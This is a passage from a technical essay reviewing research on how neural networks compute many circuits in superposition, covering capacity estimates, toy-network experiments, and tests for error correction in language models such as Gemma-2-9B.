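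The first layer has no propagation error because there is no earlier error to propagate. A network with a single layer of computation, such as the absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues, therefore has none. Linsefors and Bushnaq suggest adding noise to the inputs of such small networks to imitate the conditions in a later layer.

They also tentatively predict that each circuit in a real network should use only a small fraction of the neurons, because any connection that lets a signal through also lets noise through. Most neurons don't have to be silent, though. In the language model GPT-2, about 20% of the neurons of this kind are active at a time, far more than in the construction. But two neurons together can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which is flat below 0 and above 1, so a pair can block noise even while both neurons are on.

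### The mistake in the 2024 version

Bushnaq and Mendel's original construction had a residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output, as in a language model. They gave every circuit its own random directions in this stream. At each layer, the network read the circuits' values from the stream, computed with them in shared neurons, and wrote all the results back.

Their noise estimate was right for one layer, but Linsefors found that it fails for several layers because the noise grows too much from one layer to the next. Writing the results back requires summing the outputs of all T circuits, including idle ones, which adds a lot of noise.

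In the 2025 version, each circuit occupies a small set of neurons in every layer, and the weights run directly from one set to the next, with no residual stream. The ReLU can therefore set an idle circuit's noise to zero before it reaches the next layer. The correction did not change the 2024 post's main conclusion that the number of circuits grows with the number of weights.

### How many circuits fit

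For running circuits to be accurate on average, zTd²/D² has to be well below 1. It is harder to make every circuit accurate on every input. There are at most about Tᶻ combinations of z running circuits, and the largest of n random errors is typically about √(2 ln n) times the standard deviation. Since ln n is roughly z ln T, the worst squared error is larger than the average by a factor of order z ln T. Keeping it below 1 gives a limit of

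T ≈ D²/(z²d²)

ignoring logarithms. When z is 1, this has a simple interpretation. A circuit has d² weights per layer and the large network has D², so the network is full when the circuits together have as many weights as it does. Adler and Shavit's counting argument leads to a similar limit for logic gates.

For comparison, Linsefors's earlier post *Some costs of superposition* estimates how many features fit into n dimensions if l are active at once. With m features, the directions can be chosen so that any two overlap by no more than about √(8 ln(m)/n). The overlaps of l active features add up like the steps of a random walk, to √l times this amount. The total stays below the signal as long as m is less than exp(n/(8l)).

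This means a layer could store the values of about exp(D/(8zd))/d circuits without computing anything from them. For D = 1,000, d = 4 and z = 1, that is about 9 trillion circuits, while the formula above gives 62,500 that the layer could run. Doubling the width would multiply the number it could run by four and the number it could store by about 37 trillion.

The constants in the storage estimate are rough. A commenter pointed out that for 100 features in 100 dimensions, the formula allows only two to be active at once, although all 100 could be at right angles and active together. Linsefors accepted the objection but expected the qualitative conclusions to hold. The comparison between storage and computation depends only on storage growing exponentially and computation growing quadratically.

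### What rarity saves and what it doesn't

Rarity affects this limit only through z, the number of circuits that run at once, which falls when each circuit runs less often. With D = 1,000 and d = 4, the limit is 625 circuits if ten run at once and 62,500 if only one does. Reducing use below one circuit per input doesn't raise the limit further, because the network still has to give the right answer when a circuit does run.

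The other number, T, counts every circuit equally. A circuit that runs once in a million inputs has d² weights per layer, the same as one that runs on half of all inputs. Each circuit also adds about zd²/D² to the squared error of the running circuits in each layer after the first, regardless of how often it runs.

The payment rule from the first section needs one neuron to detect its three conditions and perhaps two more as a switch, so it would use about nine of the million weights in a layer of this size. A rule of the same size that applied to every second message would use just as many. The payment rule would be useful on one message in a million but would slightly disturb other circuits on nearly every message.

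In a network with plenty of spare capacity, using nine weights for a rare circuit has a negligible downside. In a network close to its limit, a more frequently used circuit could occupy the same nine weights and reduce the average loss by more. So the first premise can hold even if training leaves out many rare circuits. The calculation assumes that the circuits are independent. Circuits that do similar things can share weights, but their errors may then add up systematically instead of at random.

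### A test with rotations

The limit describes very wide networks and leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't show how many circuits fit into a network of a given size. *Rotations in Superposition* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) tests this directly with a network containing 557 circuits. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own randomly chosen angle and repeats the rotation in every layer after the input. The network has six layers counting the input, so a running circuit performs five rotations.

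A plain rotation isn't robust to noise, since it turns a small error into another error of the same size. The circuits therefore have a switch, the on-indicator α, which is 1 if the circuit should run and 0 if it should not. If r is one coordinate of the rotated vector, the circuit computes

ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α

When α is 1, the ReLU receives r + 1. The vector has a length of at most 1, so r + 1 is never negative and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. Subtracting α then gives r. When α is 0, the ReLU receives r − 1, which is zero or less, so the output is 0.

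Each circuit also has to pass the on-indicator from layer to layer, and corrects it using ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5). This function is 0 for α up to 0.25 and 1 for α from 0.75 up, so small errors vanish. A single ReLU would double an error at every layer. With two neurons for the on-indicator and two for the vector, each circuit is four neurons wide.

In their 2025 analysis, Linsefors and Bushnaq assumed that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. This assumption failed as soon as they tried to use it, because all the rotation circuits handle their on-indicators with identical weights. The interference from these weights would have had the same sign every time and accumulated. Linsefors and Bushnaq separated the weights that the circuits share from those that differ, and balanced the shared part with small negative weights elsewhere so that its interference averaged to zero.

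The error is the distance between the correct vector and the one read from the large network. The correct vectors have length 1, so a circuit that always returned the zero vector would have an error of 1. The table shows how long the circuits' errors stayed below 1.

| Circuits running | Average error below 1 | All 557 circuits below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One | First four rotations | First two rotations |
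| Two | First three rotations | First rotation only |
| Three | First three rotations | None |

The error search covered all 557 possibilities for one running circuit and 55,700 random combinations for two or three. There are about 155,000 possible pairs and 29 million possible triples, so the search covered only about 0.2% of the triples. The largest error found had nearly stopped changing as the sample grew, but the search could still have missed an unusually bad triple.

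### Idle circuits that switch on

The error formula for these circuits predicted errors well while they were small, but then greatly underestimated them. With one circuit running, it gives an average squared error of about 0.03 after five rotations. In the test, the error was at least 1, more than thirty times the prediction.

The formula assumes that idle circuits stay off, but in the test some switched on by mistake. Their neurons then let noise through, which switched on more circuits and so let through more noise. The paper calls this a seizure, a term it credits to a commenter, and suggests that it begins in the on-indicators of idle circuits and spreads to the rest of the network.

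This is unsurprising given the numbers in the test. An idle circuit stays off as long as its on-indicator is no more than 0.25. One running circuit can raise the indicator to 1/6, which is below that limit. Two running circuits can raise it to 1/3, which is above the limit, if each shares a different neuron with the idle circuit. For a typical pair of running circuits, roughly eight of the other 555 circuits meet this condition.

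From the second layer on, even one running circuit can cause errors. Each neuron has one bias for all the circuits it serves, so it adds up the noise of about 13 idle circuits before applying the threshold. The summed noise has a standard deviation of about √(zSTd²/D²), or 0.23 in the test, almost as large as the threshold of 0.25.

Using more copies of each neuron would limit the effect of overlaps. With at least 4z copies, no combination of z running circuits could raise an idle circuit's first reading above 0.25. But more copies also put more circuits on every neuron and make it harder to keep any two circuits from sharing more than one neuron. A group of 250 neurons contains 31,125 pairs, and no two circuits may use the same pair. A circuit with 12 copies, enough for three running circuits, uses 66 pairs, so at most 471 circuits would fit. With four copies, enough for one running circuit,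 the maximum would be 5,187. The paper's method of spacing the copies doesn't reach these maxima. With six copies, it could place at most 557 circuits, although counting pairs would allow 2,075.

At this width, errors were already hard to contain at about 2D/d, or 500 circuits. D²/d² is 62,500, and with the logarithm included the formula would suggest about 7,000. According to the authors' replies to comments, the framework works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. With D = 1,000 and d = 4, that allows 250 circuits, which is exactly D/d, the number that would fit if every circuit had its own neurons. The analysis therefore held in the range where superposition was unnecessary, and the authors acknowledge that networks small enough to run on a laptop leave little room for superposition.

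Wider networks should do better because, if the threshold stays at 0.004, the number of circuits they can hold grows with the square of the width, while the number that fit without sharing grows only linearly. At a width of 10,000, the network could hold 25,000 circuits of this size, ten times as many as would fit without sharing. When asked about the mistaken switching, the authors said that it happens only when errors get large enough, and that it should be avoidable if T, D and S are all large. This is a theoretical expectation, not a measurement. A deeper network would need a stricter threshold, since errors build up with every layer.

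One way to make the circuits more reliable at a given width is to record at the start which circuits are on and copy this information forward without recalculating it. This would work for the rotations, because the same circuits run from beginning to end. Linsefors and Bushnaq avoided it because the circuits that run in later layers of a real network probably depend on what earlier layers have computed.

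The other way is to add layers that only correct errors, like those of Hänni and colleagues. This makes the network deeper, and it works only for values from a fixed list. The network can round an on-indicator to 0 or 1, but it can't round an angle unless only certain angles are allowed. Superposition generally handles continuous values less well than discrete ones. Linsefors estimates in *Some costs of superposition* that the number of levels a network can distinguish falls as more features are active or more share the space, until only on and off remain.

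### An exact construction for one circuit at a time

Two weeks after the rotation test, *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) described a network that holds D²/d² circuits and computes them without error, provided that exactly one circuit runs on each input.

Gibson divides a layer of D neurons into D/d blocks, each large enough to hold one circuit. The weights from one block to another form a d × d matrix, which is what a circuit needs for one layer. There are (D/d)² ordered pairs of blocks, and each pair gets a circuit. The circuit assigned to the pair (i, j) starts in block i, computes its first layer on the way to block j and its second on the way back, and continues to alternate between the two.

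Besides the circuit's input, the network receives labels for the starting block and the destination block. The destination label adds a large negative bias to every other block, so only neurons in the destination can be active. The starting label supplies the circuit's own biases. Idle circuits add no noise because only one block is active at each step. Those that read from inactive blocks receive only zeros, and those that read from the active block write to blocks that the negative bias keeps inactive.

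The labels take D/d + log₂(D/d) extra neurons, and loading and unloading the values takes two extra layers. For D = 1,000 and d = 4, the network would run any one of 62,500 circuits without error, using 1,258 neurons per layer. Gibson tested a slightly less compact version with 16,384 random circuits of width 8 in a layer of 1,280 neurons. The test covered a single layer, but layers can follow one another because the output has the same format as the input.

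This is close to the maximum. If different settings of the weights and biases always produced different behaviour, a simple count of parameters would allow at most 1.5 times as many six-layer circuits of width 8. Gibson prefers exact constructions because neural networks can greatly magnify small errors, which makes the constant factors in noisy constructions large and hard to calculate.

Apart from the labels, each weight in Gibson's network belongs to exactly one circuit, but many circuits share each neuron. With D = 1,000 and d = 4, each block is the starting point of 250 circuits and the destination of 250. If a circuit ran only once in a million inputs, other circuits would still use its neurons regularly, so you couldn't detect the circuit from their activity on the remaining inputs. But it would have 16 weights of its own in each layer, as many as the most frequently used circuit,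 and deleting them would affect only that circuit.

Running only one circuit at a time is a severe restriction, and Gibson says the construction doesn't directly extend to running several. In the comments, Gibson also came to doubt the task itself. The designer may choose how each circuit's input enters the network, so the input could include a coded description of the circuit's weights. A general-purpose emulator could then run any circuit from its description. The weights would come from the input instead of being stored in the network, so the network's size would no longer limit the number of circuits. Gibson's construction doesn't exploit this, because identifying one circuit among 16,384 takes only 14 bits, far too few to describe the 64 weights in each of the circuit's layers. A reply suggested guarding against the loophole by considering only circuits that are very deep compared with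 the width of the network.

### Hand-set weights and trained ones

The rotation test shows where one design fails, but training might find better ones. *Challenge*, a post from July 2026, compares hand-set weights with trained ones on a simpler task. A network with one hidden layer has to memorise facts, each of which assigns a label to a pair of input tokens. The facts are random, so the network can't compress them.

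When 90% of the answers had to be right, trained networks memorised about 9.7 times as many facts as networks with hand-set weights. Setting only the input weights by hand and training the output weights reduced this ratio to about 3.5. When every answer had to be right, the gap between trained and fully hand-set networks widened as the networks grew. A hand-set network's failure at about 500 rotation circuits is therefore weak evidence that a trained network of the same width would fail there too.

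At the 90% standard, though, the number of facts grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in both trained and hand-set networks. The circuit limit scales the same way, which suggests that training improves the constant factor but not the scaling. The improvement may not be as large in deep circuits, because a look-up of this kind finishes after one hidden layer, before any propagation error can arise. In the rotation circuits, that error appeared in the second layer and grew with each later layer.

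## What small trained networks learn

Counting the facts a trained network has memorised doesn't show how it stores them. Researchers have therefore trained networks small enough to examine weight by weight, to see whether gradient training, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, produces shared circuits like those in the proofs. Their results bear on part of the second premise, that ordinary training stores rarely run circuits this way. They show whether training makes circuits share neurons at all, but don't address how often each circuit runs.

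### Eight athletes and six neurons

One of the smallest tasks is to recognise eight famous athletes. The network has one input for each of eight first names and eight last names, and each example turns on one first name and one last name. The network must output 1 for the eight correct pairs, such as Babe Ruth, and 0 for the 56 mismatches, such as Babe Jordan. A network with one AND neuron per athlete would need eight neurons.

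Six neurons are enough if the athletes share them. Each athlete gets a different three-digit binary number, from 000 to 111. For each digit, one neuron serves the four athletes who have a 1 there, and another serves the four who have a 0. Each neuron has a weight of 1 on both names of each of its four athletes and a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 only if both names in the input belong to its athletes. A correct pair activates three neurons, one per digit. A mismatched pair activates one neuron for each digit the two athletes have in common, at most two. The network adds up the outputs, subtracts 2.5, and accepts the pair if the result is positive.

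If Babe Ruth is 111, Peyton Manning 101 and Michael Jordan 000, the scores are as follows.

| Input | Active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Babe Ruth | 3 | 0.5 |
| Peyton Ruth | 2 | −0.5 |
| Peyton Jordan | 1 | −1.5 |
| Babe Jordan | 0 | −2.5 |

Each extra digit doubles the number of athletes but adds only two neurons, so 64 athletes need 12 neurons. Every athlete activates a different set of three neurons, which a later layer could use to look up that athlete's sport.

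A subtractive scheme needs only two neurons. Each first name gets a different number, and the matching last name gets the negative of that number, so that Babe is 1, Ruth −1, Peyton 2 and Manning −2. The two numbers add up to zero for a correct pair and to a nonzero number for a mismatch. For example, Peyton Ruth gives 2 − 1 = 1. If s is the sum, the neurons ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s) are both zero only when s is zero, so activity in either one indicates a mismatch. This works for any number of athletes, as long as no two of them share a name.

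The two neurons compute a single function, whether two numbers cancel, rather than eight separate ANDs. Every correct pair leaves both neurons at zero, so they don't identify the athlete. A network can therefore get many cases right with few neurons without computing in superposition.

A six-neuron network trained on this task mixed the two schemes. A couple of its neurons worked additively, and others formed pairs that detected mismatches. Two-neuron networks with a leaky ReLU, which scales negative inputs down instead of setting them to zero, could learn the subtractive scheme without the additive one. They learned it reliably from favourable starting weights, but otherwise needed help to get past poor solutions.

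Randomly changing each learned weight by about 10% reduced the two-neuron network's accuracy, but further training restored it. The whole-number version above would also be fragile. With eight athletes, its numbers go up to 8, so a 10% change could shift a number by 0.8, while the smallest gap between a correct pair and a mismatch is 1.

### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

The question of what a few neurons are computing also arose with a larger network. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons on a task with 100 functions, one for each input feature. They used it to test parameter decomposition, a method that splits a network's weights into parts. Each feature x is usually zero and otherwise random between −1 and 1, and the network must output x + ReLU(x). A residual connection carries x directly to the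 output, so the neurons only have to supply ReLU(x).

The simplest solution gives one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignores the other 50. When a feature is active, ignoring its function gives an average squared error of 1/6. This naive baseline therefore has an average error of 1/12, or about 0.083, over all 100 functions. The trained network had a lower loss, and each of its neurons contributed to several functions.

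Braun and colleagues concluded that the network performed more computations than it had neurons. They called this "compressed computation" rather than "computation in superposition" because they suspected the solution depended less on sparsity than it should. Their experiments on that point were inconclusive.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low loss to a side effect of the residual connection. The features enter a 1,000-dimensional space along fixed random directions, and the network reads its outputs along the same directions. A hundred random directions in this space are nearly perpendicular, but a typical pair still overlaps by about 0.03. The residual connection therefore delivers each feature together with a little of every other active feature. The correct answers don't include these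 additions, so the neurons have to cancel them. This makes the task equivalent to training a plain one-layer network to output

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a table of the overlaps with their signs reversed. The term Mx mixes the features, but it is linear and requires no ReLUs.

The network beat the naive baseline on sparse inputs only with the mixing term. It still did so when Bhagat and colleagues replaced the overlaps with other random numbers. The loss fell as these numbers grew to a typical size of about 0.03, then rose as they grew further.

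To test whether the mixing had merely helped training find a good way to compute the ReLUs, the team took a network trained with the mixing term and continued training it without that term. The loss immediately returned to the baseline.

Surprisingly, the extra term in the task lowers the loss. Part of the reason may be that ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, so half of the original target is linear, like Mx. Adding Mx strengthens this linear part in some directions of the feature space and weakens it in others. The network can then use its 50 neurons mainly for the directions where the target is strong and incur little loss from the rest. The trained neurons did read and write mainly within the 50 or so directions that M strengthens.

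Weights derived from M alone also beat the naive baseline but did not match the trained network, so the mechanism is only partly understood. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single training runs.

Braun and colleagues also trained a version with the 50 neurons divided between two layers. It has the same residual connection and the same kind of random directions, so it has the same mixing term. Its low loss is therefore no better evidence of circuits that share neurons across layers.

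### Why squared error leaves functions out

In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim removed the residual connection, which also removed the mixing term. The network computed half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest when they trained it on squared error, but it computed all of them about equally well when they trained it on the fourth power of the error. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 had the same effect as 4.

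A single neuron that must compute two functions shows why the dividing line is at 2. Suppose the functions are ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and only one feature is active at a time, with a value of 1. The neuron can compute only the first function, or it can respond to both features and send half its output to each function.

| Arrangement | Errors when x₁ = 1 | Errors when x₂ = 1 | Sum of squares | Sum of fourth powers |
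|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function only | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared equally | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | 1 | ¼ |

The two arrangements have the same total squared error. If the exponent is q instead of 2, the shared arrangement has a total error of 4 × (½)^q, which is less than 1 when q is above 2.

The tie also holds for 50 neurons and 100 functions. Each neuron can change the output along only one direction, so all possible outputs lie in a 50-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional space. The correct outputs for the 100 features, each active alone with a value of 1, are 100 perpendicular unit vectors. Their squared distances to any 50-dimensional subspace add up to exactly 50. The naive baseline achieves that total, so no arrangement of 50 neurons can beat it on squared error when one feature is active at a time. When several features are active, shared neurons also interfere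 with one another, which presumably favours the naive solution.

This argument depends on the network's outputs being plain weighted sums. The absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues learned to share neurons when trained with squared error, but its outputs passed through another ReLU, which can remove small errors.

Each function in the fourth-power solution has the shape of a ReLU but a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, and an active feature leaks into the other 99 outputs. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* shows that for F features read from d neurons, the average square of these leaks, relative to the signal, is at least (F − d)/(d(F − 1)). Here the bound is 1/99, so a feature with a value of 1 leaks about 0.08 into each other output. The squared errors then add up to at least 0.69, compared with an average of 0.5 for the naive baseline.

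The shared solution is therefore worse by squared error, but it has the advantage of making many small errors instead of the naive solution's few complete failures. A later layer could remove an error of 0.08 with a threshold, but it couldn't recover a function that the network never computed. Higher exponents in the loss give more weight to the largest errors, which brings the loss closer to the worst-case standard that Hänni and colleagues use in their proofs.

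### The learned code

The network trained on fourth-power error is simple enough to describe almost completely. Its input weights are either large and positive, around 0.34, or slightly negative, around −0.02. The large weights connect each feature to between five and seven neurons, and each neuron to between 10 and 12 features. This pattern resembles the sparse random wiring in the universal AND construction but is more regular, because training distributes the features almost evenly among the neurons.

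Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether these sets of neurons identify the features. They took the activations that one feature produced and moved them onto the neurons of another feature whose set was the same size. In every pair, the second feature's output was then the strongest. So which function the network outputs depends on which neurons are active, and much less on their exact activation values.

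The output weights do little more than reverse the input weights. The network can be approximated from a list of which neurons each feature uses and three numbers: the large input weight, the small input weight, and a scale for the outputs. This approximation's loss is only 1.13 times the trained network's, compared with 28 times for the naive baseline, 26 times for a variant of the baseline that also adds a constant to the ignored outputs, and 56 times for a random network. These ratios use the fourth power of the error, so they partly reflect how heavily that measure penalises complete failures.

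Which neurons serve each feature hardly matters either, as long as overlaps between the sets are reduced. Artificial sets of five neurons per feature, spread evenly and adjusted to reduce their overlaps, gave 1.12 times the trained network's loss. Without that adjustment, the loss was between 1.7 and 2 times the trained network's. Part of the trained network's remaining advantage comes from variation among its large weights. These weights tend to be smaller in neurons that serve more features, but this accounts for only about two-thirds of the variation.

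A larger version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons also spread its error across all the functions, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not check whether it used the same kind of code.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* also found that the loss matters, in separate experiments on 400 small networks with up to 400 neurons. After training on squared error, the leaks between features were at least 18 times the theoretical minimum, even with the best possible weighted sums. After training on the fourth power of the error, they were within 0.1% of the minimum. But an untrained random arrangement also comes very close to the minimum, so reaching it is not a sign of clever organisation.

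The same experiments measured how many features could be active at once before some feature became impossible to identify reliably from a weighted sum. The fourth-power networks did better than random arrangements on this test, but their advantage shrank from 42% to 18% as the networks became wider.

### Rare errors in a learned Bloom filter

Another network learned a similar code on a different task. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) trained a network with one hidden layer on mixtures of several tokens from a large vocabulary, each token with a random positive strength. The network had to assign equal probability to the tokens in the mixture and none to the rest. It learned to represent each token by a seemingly random set of neurons, and the output weights used exactly the same sets.

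A Bloom filter is a compact way to record which items belong to a collection. Each item has a few positions in a long list of bits, and adding the item sets those bits to 1. An item counts as present if all its bits are 1. This test never misses an item that is present, but it sometimes accepts an absent one because other items have set all its bits to 1.

The trained network seems to work in much the same way. Its hidden layer evens out the differences in strength, so the result mainly shows which neurons belong to at least one of the tokens present. The network usually assigned nearly equal probability to the correct tokens. In rare cases, the neuron sets of the tokens present together included every neuron in an absent token's set, and the network treated that token as present too.

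Gibson could not fully explain the network, whose outputs were more accurate than the reconstructed mechanism predicted. The task also used a different loss, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. This loss grows without limit as the probability given to a correct token approaches zero, so a network that ignored half the vocabulary would have a very high loss.

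The false positives matter to the search for rare procedures because, judged by output alone, they look like rarely used rules. Whenever one particular combination of tokens appears, the network adds another token that doesn't belong. This behaviour comes entirely from interference between sets of neurons that the network uses all the time, and no weights exist specifically to produce it.

### A dense solution to the AND task

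In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained networks on the universal AND task from the proofs. A typical network had 100 inputs, with exactly three on at a time, and used 1,000 neurons to compute the ANDs of all 4,950 pairs. The network learned to share neurons among the pairs through dense rather than sparse connections. Every neuron was connected to every input with one of two weights, typically about 0.1 for three-quarters of the inputs and about −0.25 for the rest.

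For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to their two weights. The table shows their outputs with a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on.

| Inputs on | Weights 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, −0.25 | Weights −0.25, 0.1 | Weights −0.25, −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
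| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two inner ones and multiplying by 4 gives 1 in the last row and 0 in the others, which is the AND. For every pair, each neuron belongs to one of these groups, so all 1,000 neurons contribute to all 4,950 answers. A third active input changes each neuron's total by 0.1 or −0.25, but these changes largely average out over the many neurons in each group.

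Newgas argues that this averaging makes the dense solution more accurate than the sparse one when few inputs are on. An approximate calculation gives a squared error of order s²/d for the dense solution and s/(√d × (log m)²) for the sparse one, where s is the number of active inputs, d the number of neurons and m the total number of inputs. This comparison is of little use for networks as small as the trained ones, because with the connection probability from the proof, the "sparse" wiring would include about two-thirds of all possible connections in a network of that size.

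Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, may also explain why Newgas found no sign of a separate neuron for each pair, even in networks with enough neurons for this. The penalty favours spreading a computation over many neurons.

Training the first layer made little difference. In *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, an earlier post, Newgas fixed the first layer's weights at random values and trained only the readout weights. The loss was worse, but only by a constant factor. This is consistent with the theorem that a random layer makes every pairwise AND readable. The experiment therefore shows that trained weights can read ANDs from thoroughly mixed neurons, but it is weaker evidence that training builds circuits for them.

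Sharing also broke down as the inputs became less sparse. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were on, some networks learned no AND, and instead output about 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs.

The training also gave extra weight to the rare cases where both members of a pair are on. With three inputs on, this is true of only three of the 4,950 pairs. Newgas therefore weighted the errors so that the three groups of pairs, those with both, one or neither member on, counted equally in total. This multiplied the weight of pairs with both members on by about 550. The weighting may explain why these networks shared neurons under squared error when the 50-neuron network did not. In the one-neuron example, sharing gives the lower squared error as soon as a missing output counts for more than a leak of the same size.

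### Reading codes from the signs of weights

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) asked whether training produces output channels like those of Adler and Shavit, where both inputs of a gate feed the same small set of neurons. They divided 16 inputs into eight pairs and trained a network with 16 hidden neurons to detect whether at least one pair had both inputs on.

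Sorting the weights by pair and looking at their signs revealed the channels. Inputs 3 and 11, which form a pair, had positive weights on the same six neurons. Inputs 3 and 4, which belong to different pairs, shared only two of the neurons that count towards a "yes". One of these neurons served four of the eight pairs.

Other neurons pushed the score towards "no". One had positive weights from inputs 3 and 4, so it lowered the score when this mismatched pair was on. Its weights from inputs 3 and 11 had opposite signs and partly cancelled, so it had little effect on the score for the correct pair. This resembles the subtractive scheme for the athletes' names, and the network again combined it with an additive one.

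This network had two neurons for every pair, so the pairs did not need to share neurons. Adler and colleagues suggest that training produces overlapping sets of neurons because there are many more overlapping arrangements than separate ones. If that is right, a neuron that responds to several unrelated things is poor evidence that a network has run out of neurons, or that it computes more functions than it has neurons.

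In a second experiment, such networks received 32 inputs and had to detect whether all four inputs in any of up to 64 groups were on. With 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, errors began when the number of groups reached the number of neurons. This limit is far below the proven one, which grows almost quadratically with the number of neurons, but the experiment's conditions were less favourable because between four and six inputs were on at a time and the negative examples were near misses, with three members of a group on.

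Adler and colleagues could often recover the network's rules from its weights alone. For formulas made of pairs, they matched each input to the other input whose first-layer weights were most similar in absolute size. This identified nearly every pair when the network had seen enough data to learn the formula well. The method uses no activations, so it doesn't depend on how often a learned pair occurs after training.

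### Errors that have nowhere to go

Almost all these networks have one hidden layer and a readout, so they don't have the propagation error that starts in the second layer. A solution that works well in these experiments might fail in the middle of a deeper network.

Suppose, for example, that a second-layer neuron read 11 of the fourth-power network's outputs, about as many features as each first-layer neuron serves. If one unrelated feature is active with a value of 1, it leaks about 0.08 into each of those outputs. With random signs, these leaks would typically add up to about 0.27. A threshold could still separate this noise from a feature with a value of 1, which produces a signal of 0.81, but it would also remove a feature with a value of 0.3, which produces only 0.24.

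Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether networks with several layers would still learn to share neurons this way, and whether they would develop anything like the error-correction layers in the proofs.

It is also unclear which of these losses best represents the training of a language model. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, and their loss, like the one in Gibson's task, discourages them from ruling out an answer completely. But the loss is still an average, so a function that matters on one token in a million contributes very little to it. The functions within each task came up about equally often in the experiments described here, so these experiments don't show what training does with a function much rarer than the rest.

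## Signs of it in language models

A language model that computes in superposition needs some way to stop errors from building up across its many layers. In their proofs, Hänni and colleagues used layers that round small errors away. Researchers can't check directly whether a language model does something similar, because nobody has a list of its true features, but they can disturb its activations and measure which disturbances persist through later layers.

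An active feature adds a large amount of one direction to the activation vector, while interference adds small amounts of many feature directions. A network that removes interference but keeps features should therefore not respond to small disturbances in any direction. As a disturbance grows, the network should start responding at a smaller size if the disturbance lies along a single feature direction than if it mixes several.

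### Activation plateaus

A small change to an activation vector in a language model's residual stream barely changes the model's final output. Once the change exceeds a certain size, the output shifts quickly. The range over which the output barely changes is called an activation plateau.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved gradually from one prompt's activation vector to another's and recorded the output along the way. The path typically crossed only one boundary between stable regions, even though hundreds or thousands of the model's internal gates switched on or off. The boundaries became sharper with training and with model size. Models with random weights had no stable regions, so the regions result from training and not from the architecture alone.

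Plateaus alone are weak evidence of error correction, because a model could be robust for other reasons. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) suggests that the residual stream lets training build many short parallel paths, so the model depends little on any one of them. This could protect the output from small disturbances, but it doesn't obviously explain why a mixture of two feature directions should have less effect than either direction alone.

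An early hint that direction matters came from Gurnee, who found that replacing an activation vector with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from the original (reported in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova et al., 2024). This may be because the reconstruction error lies partly along directions the model uses, while a random error is spread thinly over all directions.

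### One direction or a mixture of two

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested the prediction about direction. They took activation vectors from an early layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, and rotated them towards a chosen direction without changing their length. They measured how far the activations in the second-to-last layer moved, and counted the plateau as ending at the angle where the median movement over 30 short prompts passed a threshold.

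Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used contrastive directions as their main candidates for feature directions. Each is the average difference between the activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They used 33: 14 for contrasts such as gender, wealth and tense, ten for natural languages and nine for programming languages. They selected 318 pairs of directions with little overlap, and for each pair measured where the plateau ended along each direction alone and along a range of mixtures of the two.

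To compare these results, scale each direction so that a push of size 1 along it alone ends the plateau. A mixed push consists of an amount x along the first direction and y along the second. The model of the boundary is then

|x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ = 1

This curve is a superellipse. If p is 2, it is a circle, and only the overall size of the push matters. As p increases, the curve bulges outwards towards a square, where the plateau ends only when x or y reaches 1 by itself. For an even mixture, the plateau ends at a size of 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

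| Exponent p | Size of an even mixture that ends the plateau |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 2.3 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 1.19 |
| Very large | 1.41 |

An exponent of 2 is incompatible with the kind of error correction that computation in superposition requires. With that exponent, the response would depend on a weighted sum of squares, and in a space of m dimensions any such sum reduces to m perpendicular axes, each with its own sensitivity. So a model with more features than dimensions could not give every feature its own axis.

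The filter would fail even without superposition. If a model were four times as sensitive to each of two features as to a third, it would also be four times as sensitive to any mixture of the first two, so it could not block the mixture without blocking the third feature. If it were equally sensitive to all three, it would be equally sensitive to every mixture of them too.

The results for Gemma were as follows.

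| Directions | Median p | Mean p (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) |
| Random differences | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) |

MELBO searches for directions that have a large effect on later layers. The last three rows are controls. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. Random differences are the strictest control because they are built the same way as the contrastive directions, except that the paired texts have no concept in common.

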